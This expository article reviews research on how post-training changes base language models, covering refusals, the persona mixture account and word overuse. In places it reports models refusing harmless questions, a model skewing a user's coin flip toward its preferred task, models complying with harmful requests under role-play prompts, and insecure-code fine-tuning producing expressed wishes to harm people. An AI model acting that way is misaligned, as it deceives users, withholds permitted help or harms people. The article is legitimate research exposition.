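Fei and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, and found that shifted tokens cluster where the base model's top token has a low probability. When Llama-2-70b gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on grade-school mathematics problems, it disagreed with its chat version more than 90 percent of the time. Positions where the top token had a probability below 0.5 made up only 11 percent of the total but over 80 percent of the shifted positions.

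This makes a low base rank harder to interpret. If ten tokens have probabilities of around 8 percent each, the fifth-ranked token is almost as likely as the first, and a small change in the weights could swap them. Moving the fifth token to the top is a much larger change if its probability is one in a million and the first token's is 45 percent. Lin and colleagues put both cases in the same category. A low-ranked token can also begin the most probable whole response.

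### Few changed tokens, or a small change?

Lin and colleagues took the low share of shifted tokens as evidence that alignment tuning is superficial, in that it mostly teaches style and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues object with a comparison to chess. A weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, but a few moves can decide the game, and working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

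A small share of a response's tokens can also account for a very large difference in probability between it and another response. In a reply of 300 tokens, 7.8 percent is about 23 shifted tokens. The base model ranks at least three other tokens above each of them, so none can have a base probability above one quarter. Together they multiply the reply's probability by at most 4⁻²³, or about 10⁻¹⁴. Every long reply is improbable, so this does not establish where the reply ranks.

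Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of alignment tuning a shallow change can reproduce. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. They froze the rest of the base model and trained a correction ΔW, so that the scores (W + ΔW)h gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as the aligned model. In the terms of the previous section, this tilts the distribution one token at a time, because it multiplies the base probability of token w by

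exp(Δw · h)

and renormalizes, where Δw is the row of ΔW for that token. If ΔW were a positive multiple of W, the correction would only lower the temperature. The correction they obtained did more, since it replaced a heading mark with "To" at the start of a mathematics answer.

On Llama-2 models, the new output layer recovered on average 58 percent of alignment tuning's gain in grade-school math and 78 percent of its gain on a truthfulness test. The 7-billion-parameter model's math accuracy rose from 3.7 to 14.0 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the chat version. The correction matched the aligned model closely for roughly the first ten tokens and less well after that. The early shifts may therefore be as superficial as Lin and colleagues thought, while some of the rarer late ones need changes deeper in the network.

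In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a single late shift decides the answer to a problem asking for the sum of $204, $160 and $330. The base model with the new output layer set out the steps neatly but then wrote $894, while the aligned model correctly wrote $694. At the first digit of the answer, the base model's top choice was 8 and the aligned model's was 6. A count of shifted tokens gives this digit the same weight as a shifted token like "Hello".

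Hewitt and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that the change is simple by writing one by hand. Their adapter gives each possible next token w a score r(w, c), where c is the prompt and everything generated so far. It then multiplies the base probability by the exponential of that score:

q(w | c) = p(w | c) exp(r(w, c)) / Z(c)

Three rules determine the score. The first steadily raises the score of the end-of-text token as the response gets longer. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout the response. It strongly suppresses the left angle bracket, which the base model tends to copy from the template, and words such as "I" and "We", which tend to begin the model's mistaken refusals. The third penalizes any token already in the response. Hewitt and colleagues measured each rule's contribution by removing it.

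| Llama-2-7B with | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| No rules | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| All except the stopping rule | 10.4% |
| All except the repetition penalty | 14.3% |
| All except the fixed token changes | 16.3% |

Removing the stopping rule hurts performance the most, which is consistent with the base model's tendency to keep writing after it has answered. All three rules tilt the distribution, because the factors they apply don't depend on the probability the base model gave a token. A score of +4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55, which is enough to raise a token with a probability of 1 percent above one that had 30 percent.

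The tilt acts on tokens, however, and does not translate directly into a reward on whole responses. Multiplying the factors along a response y gives

log [q(y) / p(y)] = Σ r(y_t, c_t) − Σ log Z(c_t)

where c_t is the text before token y_t. The second sum differs between responses, so two responses with equal total scores can gain different amounts.

A win rate of 24.4 percent is far from parity. Hewitt and colleagues also tuned the rules and their strengths by hand on separate test instructions, and they concede that only one of the paper's three sample answers is really good. The experiment supports the idea that a simple change turns a base model's output into recognizable answers, but it doesn't show that a simple change can make the model answer as well as a tuned one.

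### Supplying part of the text

Prompting can make a base model follow instructions without changing its next-token probabilities for a given text. Lin and colleagues placed the same 1,011-token prompt before each instruction. It contains a description of a helpful assistant and three worked examples, which open warmly, use numbered points where appropriate, and close with a short summary or an offer of further help. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 5.

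| Base model | Plain question-and-answer layout | Three styled examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 3.05 | 4.22 | 4.10 |
| Mistral-7b | | 4.57 | 4.36 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.70 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

The tuned versions here are the official chat and instruct models. Vicuna, another tuned version of Llama-2-7b, scored 4.43, higher than the prompted base model. The style of the examples mattered a lot, and Llama-2-7b scored only 3.32 with examples in a plain style. For Mistral-7b, a different set of three styled examples gave almost the same result as the original set.

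A base model gives good answers substantial probability when the right introduction precedes the instruction. This is conditioning, which leaves the model's ranking of responses to the bare instruction unchanged. A tuned model that ranks the same answers highly without the introduction may well have reordered those responses.

The prompt also works less well outside open-ended conversation. On eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, Fei and colleagues found that Llama-2-70b averaged 47.6 percent with Lin and colleagues' examples and 56.7 percent after alignment tuning. OLMo-7b averaged 16.2 percent with the examples, 28.9 percent with a plain instruction, and 39.2 percent after alignment tuning. It did worse with the examples than with the plain instruction partly because it started refusing harmless questions.

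Fei and colleagues' own method, Nudging, inserts words from a small aligned model while a large base model writes the response. The base model writes until the probability of its top next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small model then adds one word, and the base model continues. The small model also determines when the response ends. In most cases it contributes about 10 percent of the tokens, mostly formatting and transitions.

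Llama-2-70b's average on the eleven benchmarks rose from 33.8 to 57.9 percent when a 7-billion-parameter chat model provided these words. This was slightly above the average of Llama-2-70b's own chat version, while the small model alone averaged 42.5 percent. In one example, the task was to add up the slices of an apple that three people ate. On its own, Llama-2-70b answered 3 and then repeated the question. With the small model's help, it began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step" and reached the correct answer, 6.

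Nudging also conditions the base model, since each inserted word becomes part of the text the model continues. The inserted words follow another model's ranking, so the two models together can favor a response that the base model ranks below others, even though the base model has not been trained further.

### Training on responses alone

Instruction tuning normally trains a model on instructions paired with responses. Hewitt and colleagues trained on the LIMA responses alone, a procedure they call response tuning. The resulting Llama-2-7B still won 43.3 percent of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, and OLMo-7B won 43.7 percent. Some LIMA responses begin by restating the instruction, which could have taught the models how responses relate to instructions, but removing most of these restatements left OLMo-7B's win rate almost unchanged.

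To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions and checked whether a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4 percent of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4 percent after it. For OLMo-7B, the rates were 74.5 and 74.3 percent. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model can rank the right response above the wrong one while ranking text that is not a response, such as another request, above both.

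On this account, response tuning resembles tilting the base model's distribution by a reward for being written like a response. If tuning multiplied the probability of every such text by the same factor, the right response would stay more probable than the wrong one, and both could overtake the further request. This would reorder responses relative to other continuations without teaching the model which answer belongs to which instruction. Sharpening could not produce this reordering, because the further request started out more probable. The ranking test doesn't establish that tuning fully preserves the order among responses, because two models can each get 80 percent of pairs right and disagree about which pairs.

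The training responses need not resemble the desired ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on solutions to grade-school math problems, and it won 23.7 percent of comparisons on general instructions. A model trained on poems won 22.9 percent, and it answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. A model trained on records of chess games won only 2.1 percent, because it responded to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened partly because chess games begin with one of very few moves.

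*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) confirmed the main result on four newer base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Human raters accepted 90 percent of the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B's answers, averaged over three training sets. But on a benchmark that splits each instruction into separate requirements, the response-tuned Llama-3.1-8B met 69 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the normally tuned version. For instance, when asked to put keywords in brackets after each exam question, the response-tuned model put them before the question. Pairing responses with instructions seems to matter more for following such details than for answering at all.

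An and colleagues obtained a similar effect by placing example responses, without their instructions, in a base model's prompt. So training on examples and putting them in the prompt can lead to similar behavior, although only training changes how the model ranks responses when the prompt contains just the instruction.

### Assistant transcripts in pretraining data

Base models could learn to match answers with questions from ordinary text. An and colleagues point to threads on sites such as Stack Exchange, which are common in pretraining data. Transcripts of conversations with assistants also contain the greetings, numbered lists and closing offers of help that Lin and colleagues found among the shifted tokens. If the transcripts keep their chat markers, the base model learns meaningful probabilities for the markers too.

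Hewitt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that including instruction data in pretraining was becoming common. They could not rule it out for Llama-2-7B, so they repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any. The results were similar, which suggests that response tuning works without deliberately added instruction data, although web text may contain some anyway.

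Pretraining on more transcripts would leave less for post-training to change. Suppose assistant-style replies make up 0.5 percent of a base model's output after a bare instruction. Raising them to 95 percent by tilting means multiplying their odds by about 3,800. If pretraining on transcripts had already brought them to 20 percent, a factor of 76 would be enough. Some replies that an older base model ranked below a further request would already rank above it, so post-training could raise them by sharpening alone. The same assistant behavior can therefore require reordering in one base model and only sharpening in another.

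Newer base models still don't follow instructions reliably. An and colleagues report that the four they tested rarely gave valid responses before tuning. In Fei and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-27b averaged 12.4 percent on the eleven benchmarks without tuning or examples, well below the older Llama-2-70b's 33.8 percent, although its aligned version reached 74.4 percent. The untuned Llama-3.2-3B also scored low in Yun and colleagues' 2025 work, with 18.0 percent on IFEval. These models differ in far more than their share of transcripts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of transcripts. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, one with transcripts and one without, and compare the probabilities they give to the same complete responses.

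## Refusals

Many base models refuse often when the prompt presents the text as a conversation with an assistant, even though Lin and colleagues found refusal words among the tokens that ranked low in the base model and rose after alignment tuning.

### How often base models refuse

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. They used greedy decoding and counted an output as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the instructions and the chat models 90 percent. All the prompts marked who was speaking. Qwen received its ordinary chat template, and Gemma a slightly altered one, because with the original it mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. For LLaMA, the researchers used the prompt layout of its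 chat version, Vicuna, without the usual opening description of a helpful assistant.

LLaMA 1 refused about half the instructions even though its web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT refusals in later pretraining text can't fully explain why base models refuse. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, and often claimed that the speaker didn't understand or didn't know how, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. People often write "Sorry, I can't help with that" online, and a base model may have learned the phrase from them.

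Pythia 12B, whose public pretraining data predates ChatGPT, refused only 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt just labeled the user's and the assistant's turns. Conditioning it on Vicuna's description of a helpful assistant as well raised the rate to 100 percent, although many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence.

Newer base models vary even more in how often they refuse. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports refusal rates for three of them on 200 direct harmful requests, before and after post-training.

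| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% |

The paper suggests that developers may now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behavior to it. The base version of Qwen3.5-9B already refused almost as often as the post-trained version.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used different harmful requests and counted only outputs that opened with refusal keywords. It reports a refusal rate of 21 percent for the same Llama-3.1-8B base model, less than half the figure in the table. The rate rose to 99 percent after supervised fine-tuning and was 98 percent in the official instruct model. All three versions refused at most 1 percent of harmless requests, so the base model already distinguished between the two kinds of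 request to some extent.

Post-training doesn't always produce a model that refuses harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 percent of those in one benchmark. The model's developers have not published their alignment data, so outsiders can't tell whether the data contained few refusals or whether something else in training weakened them.

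### From first tokens to refusals

Generating and judging full responses is slow, so a cheaper method estimates the chance of a refusal from the first token. One chooses a set S of tokens that often open refusals, such as "I", "Sorry" and "As", and adds up their next-token probabilities after the request x:

R(x) = Σ p(t | x), for t in S

The exact probability of a refusal is a sum over every possible first token, in which each term also includes the chance that the text goes on to refuse:

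P(refusal | x) = Σ p(t | x) × P(refusal | x, t)

The shortcut sets the second factor to one for tokens in S and to zero for all others. Both values can be badly wrong. If "I" has a probability of 0.4 but only a quarter of the texts that begin with it are refusals, it contributes 0.1 to the true figure and 0.4 to the estimate. A refusal that begins "That would be dangerous" contributes nothing to the estimate. The error is probably worse for base models, whose refusals are not concentrated in a few standard openings. Tuning can also change the error, so a rise in R(x) may partly reflect a change of wording.

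Scoring by opening phrases has similar problems, even though it looks at more than one token. An and colleagues list the cases that a simple judge misclassified. Some responses open with a refusal or a warning but then supply the information. Others never refuse outright but offer different advice. The team wrote a prompt that has a language model reason through such cases before judging them. With this prompt, the model correctly classified 98.3 percent of 120 test responses, half of which were chosen to be difficult. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase matching even less reliable for reasoning models.

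A refusal rate also averages over requests. Under greedy decoding, a rate of 48 percent means that the model refused 48 of every 100 requests. For each of the other 52, a refusal might have been almost as likely as the model's actual output, or almost impossible. Sharpening could produce refusals much more easily in the first case than in the second.

### Much of the change is in the opening

Tuned models tend to open their refusals with the same few phrases. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two tuned models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and an instruction-tuned Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

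They then supplied such openings to the base versions of both models and let them continue. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting outputs were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful | Gemma-7B base, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A harmless output isn't necessarily a refusal, because an untuned model may wander off the subject. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from a model trained on a great deal of ordinary text, in which people who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it. The longer opening works better than "I apologize" because it leaves fewer ways to continue. So tuning mainly has to make the model start a refusal, since the base model already has most of what it needs to finish one.

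To measure where tuning changed the models, Qi and colleagues took a fixed set of responses that complied with the requests and computed the KL divergence between the tuned and base models' next-token distributions at each token. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They suggest that once nearly all of a model's own samples open with a refusal, reinforcement learning has little effect on anything else.

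Refusals don't always work this way. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the user's intent before deciding whether to help. It diverges from the base model throughout the assessment, then less once it has written its decision. The base model begins answering at once, so tuning has to teach the model to write an entire passage that the base model would seldom write, not just a different opening.

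A change confined to the opening of a response can still reorder responses, so it isn't necessarily sharpening. Suppose tuning altered only the probabilities of the first few tokens and left every later next-token probability as it was. All responses that share an opening would then gain or lose by the same factor, and any two of them would imply an exponent of exactly 1. A refusal and an answer have different openings, so they could imply almost any exponent, including a negative one, which would mean their order had reversed. Such a change would tilt the base model's distribution by a reward for how the response begins.

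### What sharpening could produce

Raising the base distribution to a power can produce refusals if the base model puts enough probability on one stock phrase, as the earlier arithmetic showed. It is less obvious whether this could also produce an assistant that refuses harmful requests and answers similar harmless ones.

Suppose that after a harmful request, a base model gives one stock refusal a probability of 1 percent, and after a similar harmless request, one in 100,000. In both cases it divides the rest evenly among 10⁶⁵ answers, about as many as 216 successive choices between two equally likely tokens would produce. If r is the probability of the refusal and N the number of answers, the odds of refusing under a power α are approximately

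r^α × N^(α−1)

| α | Refuses the harmful request | Refuses the harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.05 | 93% | 1% |
| 1.2 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At α = 1.05, sharpening alone produces an assistant that refuses selectively. At α = 1.2, the model refuses everything, because even a very rare stock phrase is far more probable than any single long answer. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since real answers are not equally likely and the empty string or a one-word reply would also compete with the refusal. Still, selective refusal is possible under a power of the base distribution, though only in a narrow range of exponents in this example. An exponent slightly above 1 can also change the opening a lot while hardly altering the tokens after it, so the divergence that Qi and colleagues measured is compatible with very mild sharpening as well as with tilting.

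The single-exponent test would distinguish sharpening from reordering. If α = 1.05 accounts for the refusals, an answer that was ten times as probable as another under the base model should be 11.2 times as probable under the tuned model, for both the harmless and the harmful request. If refusals have moved relative to answers by far more than that exponent allows, sharpening alone doesn't explain the change.

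Long, explained refusals are more likely to involve reordering. In an example from Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal is 325 tokens long. If the tuned model gave each of those tokens a probability of 0.99 and the base model gave each 0.5, the complete refusal would have a probability of about 4 percent under the tuned model and 10⁻⁹⁸ under the base model. A base model that refuses at all would almost certainly rank "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", followed by a stop, above the 325-token refusal. If the tuned model gives the short refusal less than 4 percent of the time, training has reversed their order, whereas sharpening would have favored the short refusal even more.

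Some of the best evidence of reordering may come from harmless requests, which an assistant doesn't refuse. In the example above, the base model ranks the stock refusal far above every individual answer. If a tuned assistant gives one particular helpful answer a higher probability than the stock refusal, tuning has changed their order.

The experiments described here measure how often models refuse, whether their outputs are harmful, or how next-token distributions differ. None reports the log-probabilities of complete refusals and complete answers under both a base model and its tuned version. For the open models, this would not be difficult to measure, since anyone can download both sets of weights and score the same strings.

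Some indirect evidence favors tilting. An and colleagues extended response tuning to refusals by mixing 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 training responses. Each refusal explained which rule the request would break. The tuned models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together, and wrongly refused harmless requests about as often as those models did. As with ordinary responses, training could have raised the likelihood of refusals as a class, so that they became more likely than answers only where the base model already gave refusals a fairly high likelihood.

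Evidence about the models' internal workings is harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* computes a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. This direction was very different in the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the equivalent direction for true and false statements was nearly identical. Adding the instruct model's refusal direction to its internal vectors made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 percent. In a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, the base model's direction still produced refusals 85 percent of the time. The later stages of post-training therefore seem to have changed the mechanism more than supervised fine-tuning did. But this doesn't establish whether the ranking of responses changed, because a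 model could compute refusals in a new way and keep its old ranking, or strengthen the old mechanism until refusals overtook answers that used to rank higher.

Sharpening could account for the decision to refuse in a base model like Qwen3.5-9B, which already refuses nearly everything harmful. It is a less natural explanation for Ministral-3-8B, whose refusal rate rose from 29.5 to 85.5 percent, although it could still explain the increase if the base model's refusals were concentrated in a stock phrase. The long explanations that many assistants attach to their refusals probably come from reordering, unless the base model learned to write such explanations during pretraining.

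### Refusals learned in pretraining

Some researchers now add refusals with explanations to the pretraining text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful web pages and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a corpus that included the rewritten pages. They turned the worst pages into dialogues where one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines, says why, and where possible suggests an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, so that the model would not tie refusing to a single format. They rewrote less harmful pages as educational text about the same subjects, and marked unsafe passages with special tags.

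The base models were given the beginning of a harmful text to complete. A model with standard pretraining produced harmful completions 44 percent of the time, and the model with the full set of changes did so 11 percent of the time. These rates measure harm rather than refusals, so part of the drop may come from completions that are harmless but don't refuse.

Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests after instruction tuning and further training on grade-school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. The first row is for ordinary web data, and the last three rows add one kind of text at a time to separate the contribution of each.

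| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts as well | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text from the training data made the model slightly less likely to refuse. This counts against a popular explanation for why recent base models refuse, which is that filtering leaves them with no examples of compliance. At least at this size, a model trained without harmful text still completes harmful requests, and it has had less opportunity to learn that people decline them.

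Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, confirmed this and varied the timing. They introduced the same kinds of text at the start of a 600-billion-token run, or after 20 or 60 percent of it, and used only safe web text until then. Under ordinary sampling, the base models that received these texts after 20 or 60 percent of the run were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. Base models trained on similar amounts of web text can therefore differ in how readily they comply because refusals entered their data at different times.

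Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, added a different behavior to the pretraining text. They split documents into segments of up to about 100 words and inserted a short verdict after each, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. After an unsafe verdict they placed an end-of-text token, so the model learned to stop there. When they later fine-tuned a model on responses with the same kind of verdicts, it recognized 91.2 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4 percent for a model that saw the verdicts only in post-training. The model had already learned in pretraining that a document could end after an unsafe passage, so post-training could make stopping there more likely without starting from a very low probability.

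## The assistant persona and its habits of style

Refusing is one trait of a broader character. An assistant also presents itself as an AI system, stays polite and patient, and writes in a style many readers now recognize. Post-training could produce the character and the style in different ways.

### A base model as a mixture of authors

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and a base model's next-token probabilities depend on which kind seems to be writing. After the locked-door question, it could be a forum poster, a locksmith or an AI assistant. One account of post-training writes the base model's response probabilities as a weighted sum over such authors:

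p(y) = Σ w(a) p(y | a)

Here w(a) is the probability, given the prompt, that author a is writing the response, and p(y | a) is the probability that author a would write response y. In the simplest version of the account, persona training increases w(a) for the assistant and leaves p(y | a) unchanged for every author.

Suppose the forum poster has a weight of 0.8 and writes one of two posts, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The assistant has a weight of 0.2 and gives one of two pieces of advice, with probabilities of 75 and 25 percent. Training then raises the assistant's weight to 0.9.

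| Response | Base | Authors reweighted | Power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post 1 | 48% | 6% | 64.4% |
| Forum post 2 | 32% | 4% | 28.6% |
| Advice 1 | 15% | 67.5% | 6.3% |
| Advice 2 | 5% | 22.5% | 0.7% |

Reweighting preserves the ratio between the two posts and the ratio between the two pieces of advice, so each pair implies an exponent of 1. But it reverses the likelihood order of the first post and the first piece of advice, which implies an exponent of about −2.1, so no single power of the base distribution fits all three pairs.

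Reweighting is a form of tilting. Dividing the new probability of a response by the old one gives

q(y) / p(y) = Σ p(a | y) × w′(a) / w(a)

where w′(a) is the new weight and p(a | y) is the probability that author a wrote the response, judging from its text. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on how much it reads like the assistant's work.

The formula also implies that no response's probability can grow by a larger factor than the weight of the most favored author. If the assistant had a base weight of 1 percent, no response could become more than 100 times as probable. The illustrative 325-token refusal discussed earlier rose from 10⁻⁹⁸ to 4 percent, far more than reweighting an author with a realistic base weight could produce. In a case like that, training must have changed what the assistant writes as well as how often it appears.

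### When sharpening would pick the assistant

Sharpening can also favor the assistant, if its text is predictable enough. When no two authors write the same response, raising the base distribution to the power α gives each author a share proportional to

w(a)^α × exp((1 − α) H_α(a))

where H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of that author's responses. If the assistant has a weight of 1 percent and a forum poster has the other 99, then at α = 2 the assistant overtakes the poster once its entropy is lower by 2 log 99, or about 9.2. Over 200 tokens, that is a difference of only 0.046 per token. An author whose word choices are slightly easier to predict can win from a very small starting weight.

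Sharpening favors the more predictable writer only if the responses have similar lengths. An assistant that writes 300 tokens with an entropy of 0.5 each has a total of 150, while a poster who writes 60 tokens with an entropy of 2 each has a total of 120. Sharpening would favor the poster here, even though the assistant is far more predictable from token to token.

Reweighting authors keeps the assistant's replies in the same proportions as in the base model, while sharpening makes the likely replies even likelier. If a tuned model tells the same joke every time someone asks for one, reweighting can't fully explain this unless the assistant in the base model already told only that joke.

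The mixture also helps explain why Lin and colleagues found most shifted tokens near the start of a reply. The opening words of a reply are evidence about its author. Suppose the assistant has a weight of 1 percent in the mixture and begins half its replies with a phrase that other authors use to begin one reply in a thousand. After that phrase, the probability that the assistant is writing rises to 83 percent. The base model's later predictions would then mostly match the assistant's without any post-training.

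### Looking for the assistant inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in models' activations, the vectors a model computes while processing text. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles while answering the same 240 questions, and averaged the activations for each role. The averages differed most along a direction from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the assistant's average activations and those of the other roles.

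Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the tuned Gemma model's responses to its base version, the two models' main directions were nearly identical. They also added the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to the activations of the base models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often, and religious or spiritual purposes less often.

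These results fit the idea that training gives more weight to an existing kind of author. But Lu and colleagues think the axis picked up further associations during post-training, including being an AI. If so, training also altered the assistant's text. As with the refusal direction, a shared direction doesn't show that the assistant's replies kept the same proportions as in the base model.

Post-trained models can still play other characters. When Lu and colleagues prompted models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful responses 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent without those prompts. The mixture account explains this as a shift in the odds between characters. A tuned model might favor the assistant by 999 to 1 after an ordinary question, but a prompt that favors another character by 10,000 to 1 would put that character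 ahead by about 10 to 1.

Models can also drift away from the assistant persona without being asked to play another character. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona.

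### Training examples as evidence about the author

A post on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog makes a broader case. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They also describe a stricter view in which fine-tuning amounts to conditioning the base model, with the training examples as evidence about who is writing. In the notation used here, the weights after training on examples (x₁, y₁) to (x_n, y_n) would be

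w′(a) ∝ w(a) × p(y₁ | x₁, a) × … × p(y_n | x_n, a)

If one author would be twice as likely as another to write each response, each example doubles the odds in favor of the first author, so ten examples multiply those odds by about a thousand.

Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. The mixture account would explain this, because malicious authors write insecure code more readily than conscientious ones, so training on such examples would give malicious authors more weight. The effect largely disappears when the user's message asks for insecure code. On the mixture account, this is because a helpful author would then write it too, so the examples are weak evidence of which author is writing.

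Marks and colleagues also point to behavior that post-training had no obvious reason to reward. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When the researchers started another Claude model's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard plot in stories about AI. Both responses resemble what characters say in human writing.

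A coin-flip test is harder to reconcile with the strict view. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue from the words "it came up". One was a task the model tends to choose, and the other was a harmful task it tends to avoid. In one version, it continued with the side leading to its preferred task 88 percent of the time and with the other side 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions, including some with the sides swapped, the tuned model strongly favored the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each side about 50 percent.

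Sharpening the token probabilities is not a plausible explanation, because raising an even split to any power leaves it even. If the base model had favored the side that led to the preferred task by 51 to 49, reaching 88 to 1 would take an exponent of about 112, and the base model would have to keep favoring that task each time the sides were swapped. Reweighting doesn't fit easily either. The user is the one writing, so making the assistant a more likely author of replies should leave the user's coin fair. Reweighting could account for the result by adding an author who writes both sides of the conversation and arranges events to suit the assistant, but an account that can add authors whenever it needs them predicts very little.

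Marks and colleagues think the strict view is too strong but still find the looser one useful. Outside a chat, tuned models often continue text much as base models do. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a programming notebook and wrote the rest of the file. Post-training had apparently changed which author the model favored in a chat without changing it much elsewhere. The same model's likelihoods might therefore appear thoroughly reordered when tested with the chat template but almost unchanged without it.

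### Overused words

Changing the author can change the whole style of a text, because a consultant uses different words from a forum poster. But assistants also use some words more often than people do when writing the same kind of text. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) tracked such words in scientific English, where "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words between 2020 and 2024.

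In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2-3B to see where in training word overuse begins. They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, used GPT-4o to remove repetition and commentary from the continuations, and counted the remaining words.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
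|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |

The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. The largest ratios are unreliable, because a rate of 0.6 per million words means only one or two occurrences in the base model's 2.3 million words. The list also includes "radar" and "theanine", probably because a few abstracts were about them. The 29-fold increase in "underscore" is based on more data.

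Sharpening next-token probabilities could not easily produce such a rise. No probability can exceed one, so if both models chose words in the same contexts, a word could become 29 times as common only if many of its uses came from positions where the base model gave it a probability below about 3.4 percent. Sharpening raises the probability of such an unlikely word only where every alternative is also unlikely. Sharpening the probabilities of whole responses could have a larger effect if "underscore" led to unusually predictable continuations, but nothing about the word makes that likely.

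Comparing base and instruct models can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the instruct model also went through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters favor the flagged words. They had the instruct model write many abstracts from the same notes, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many flagged words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding 187, mainly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the abstract with more flagged words 52.4 percent of the time.

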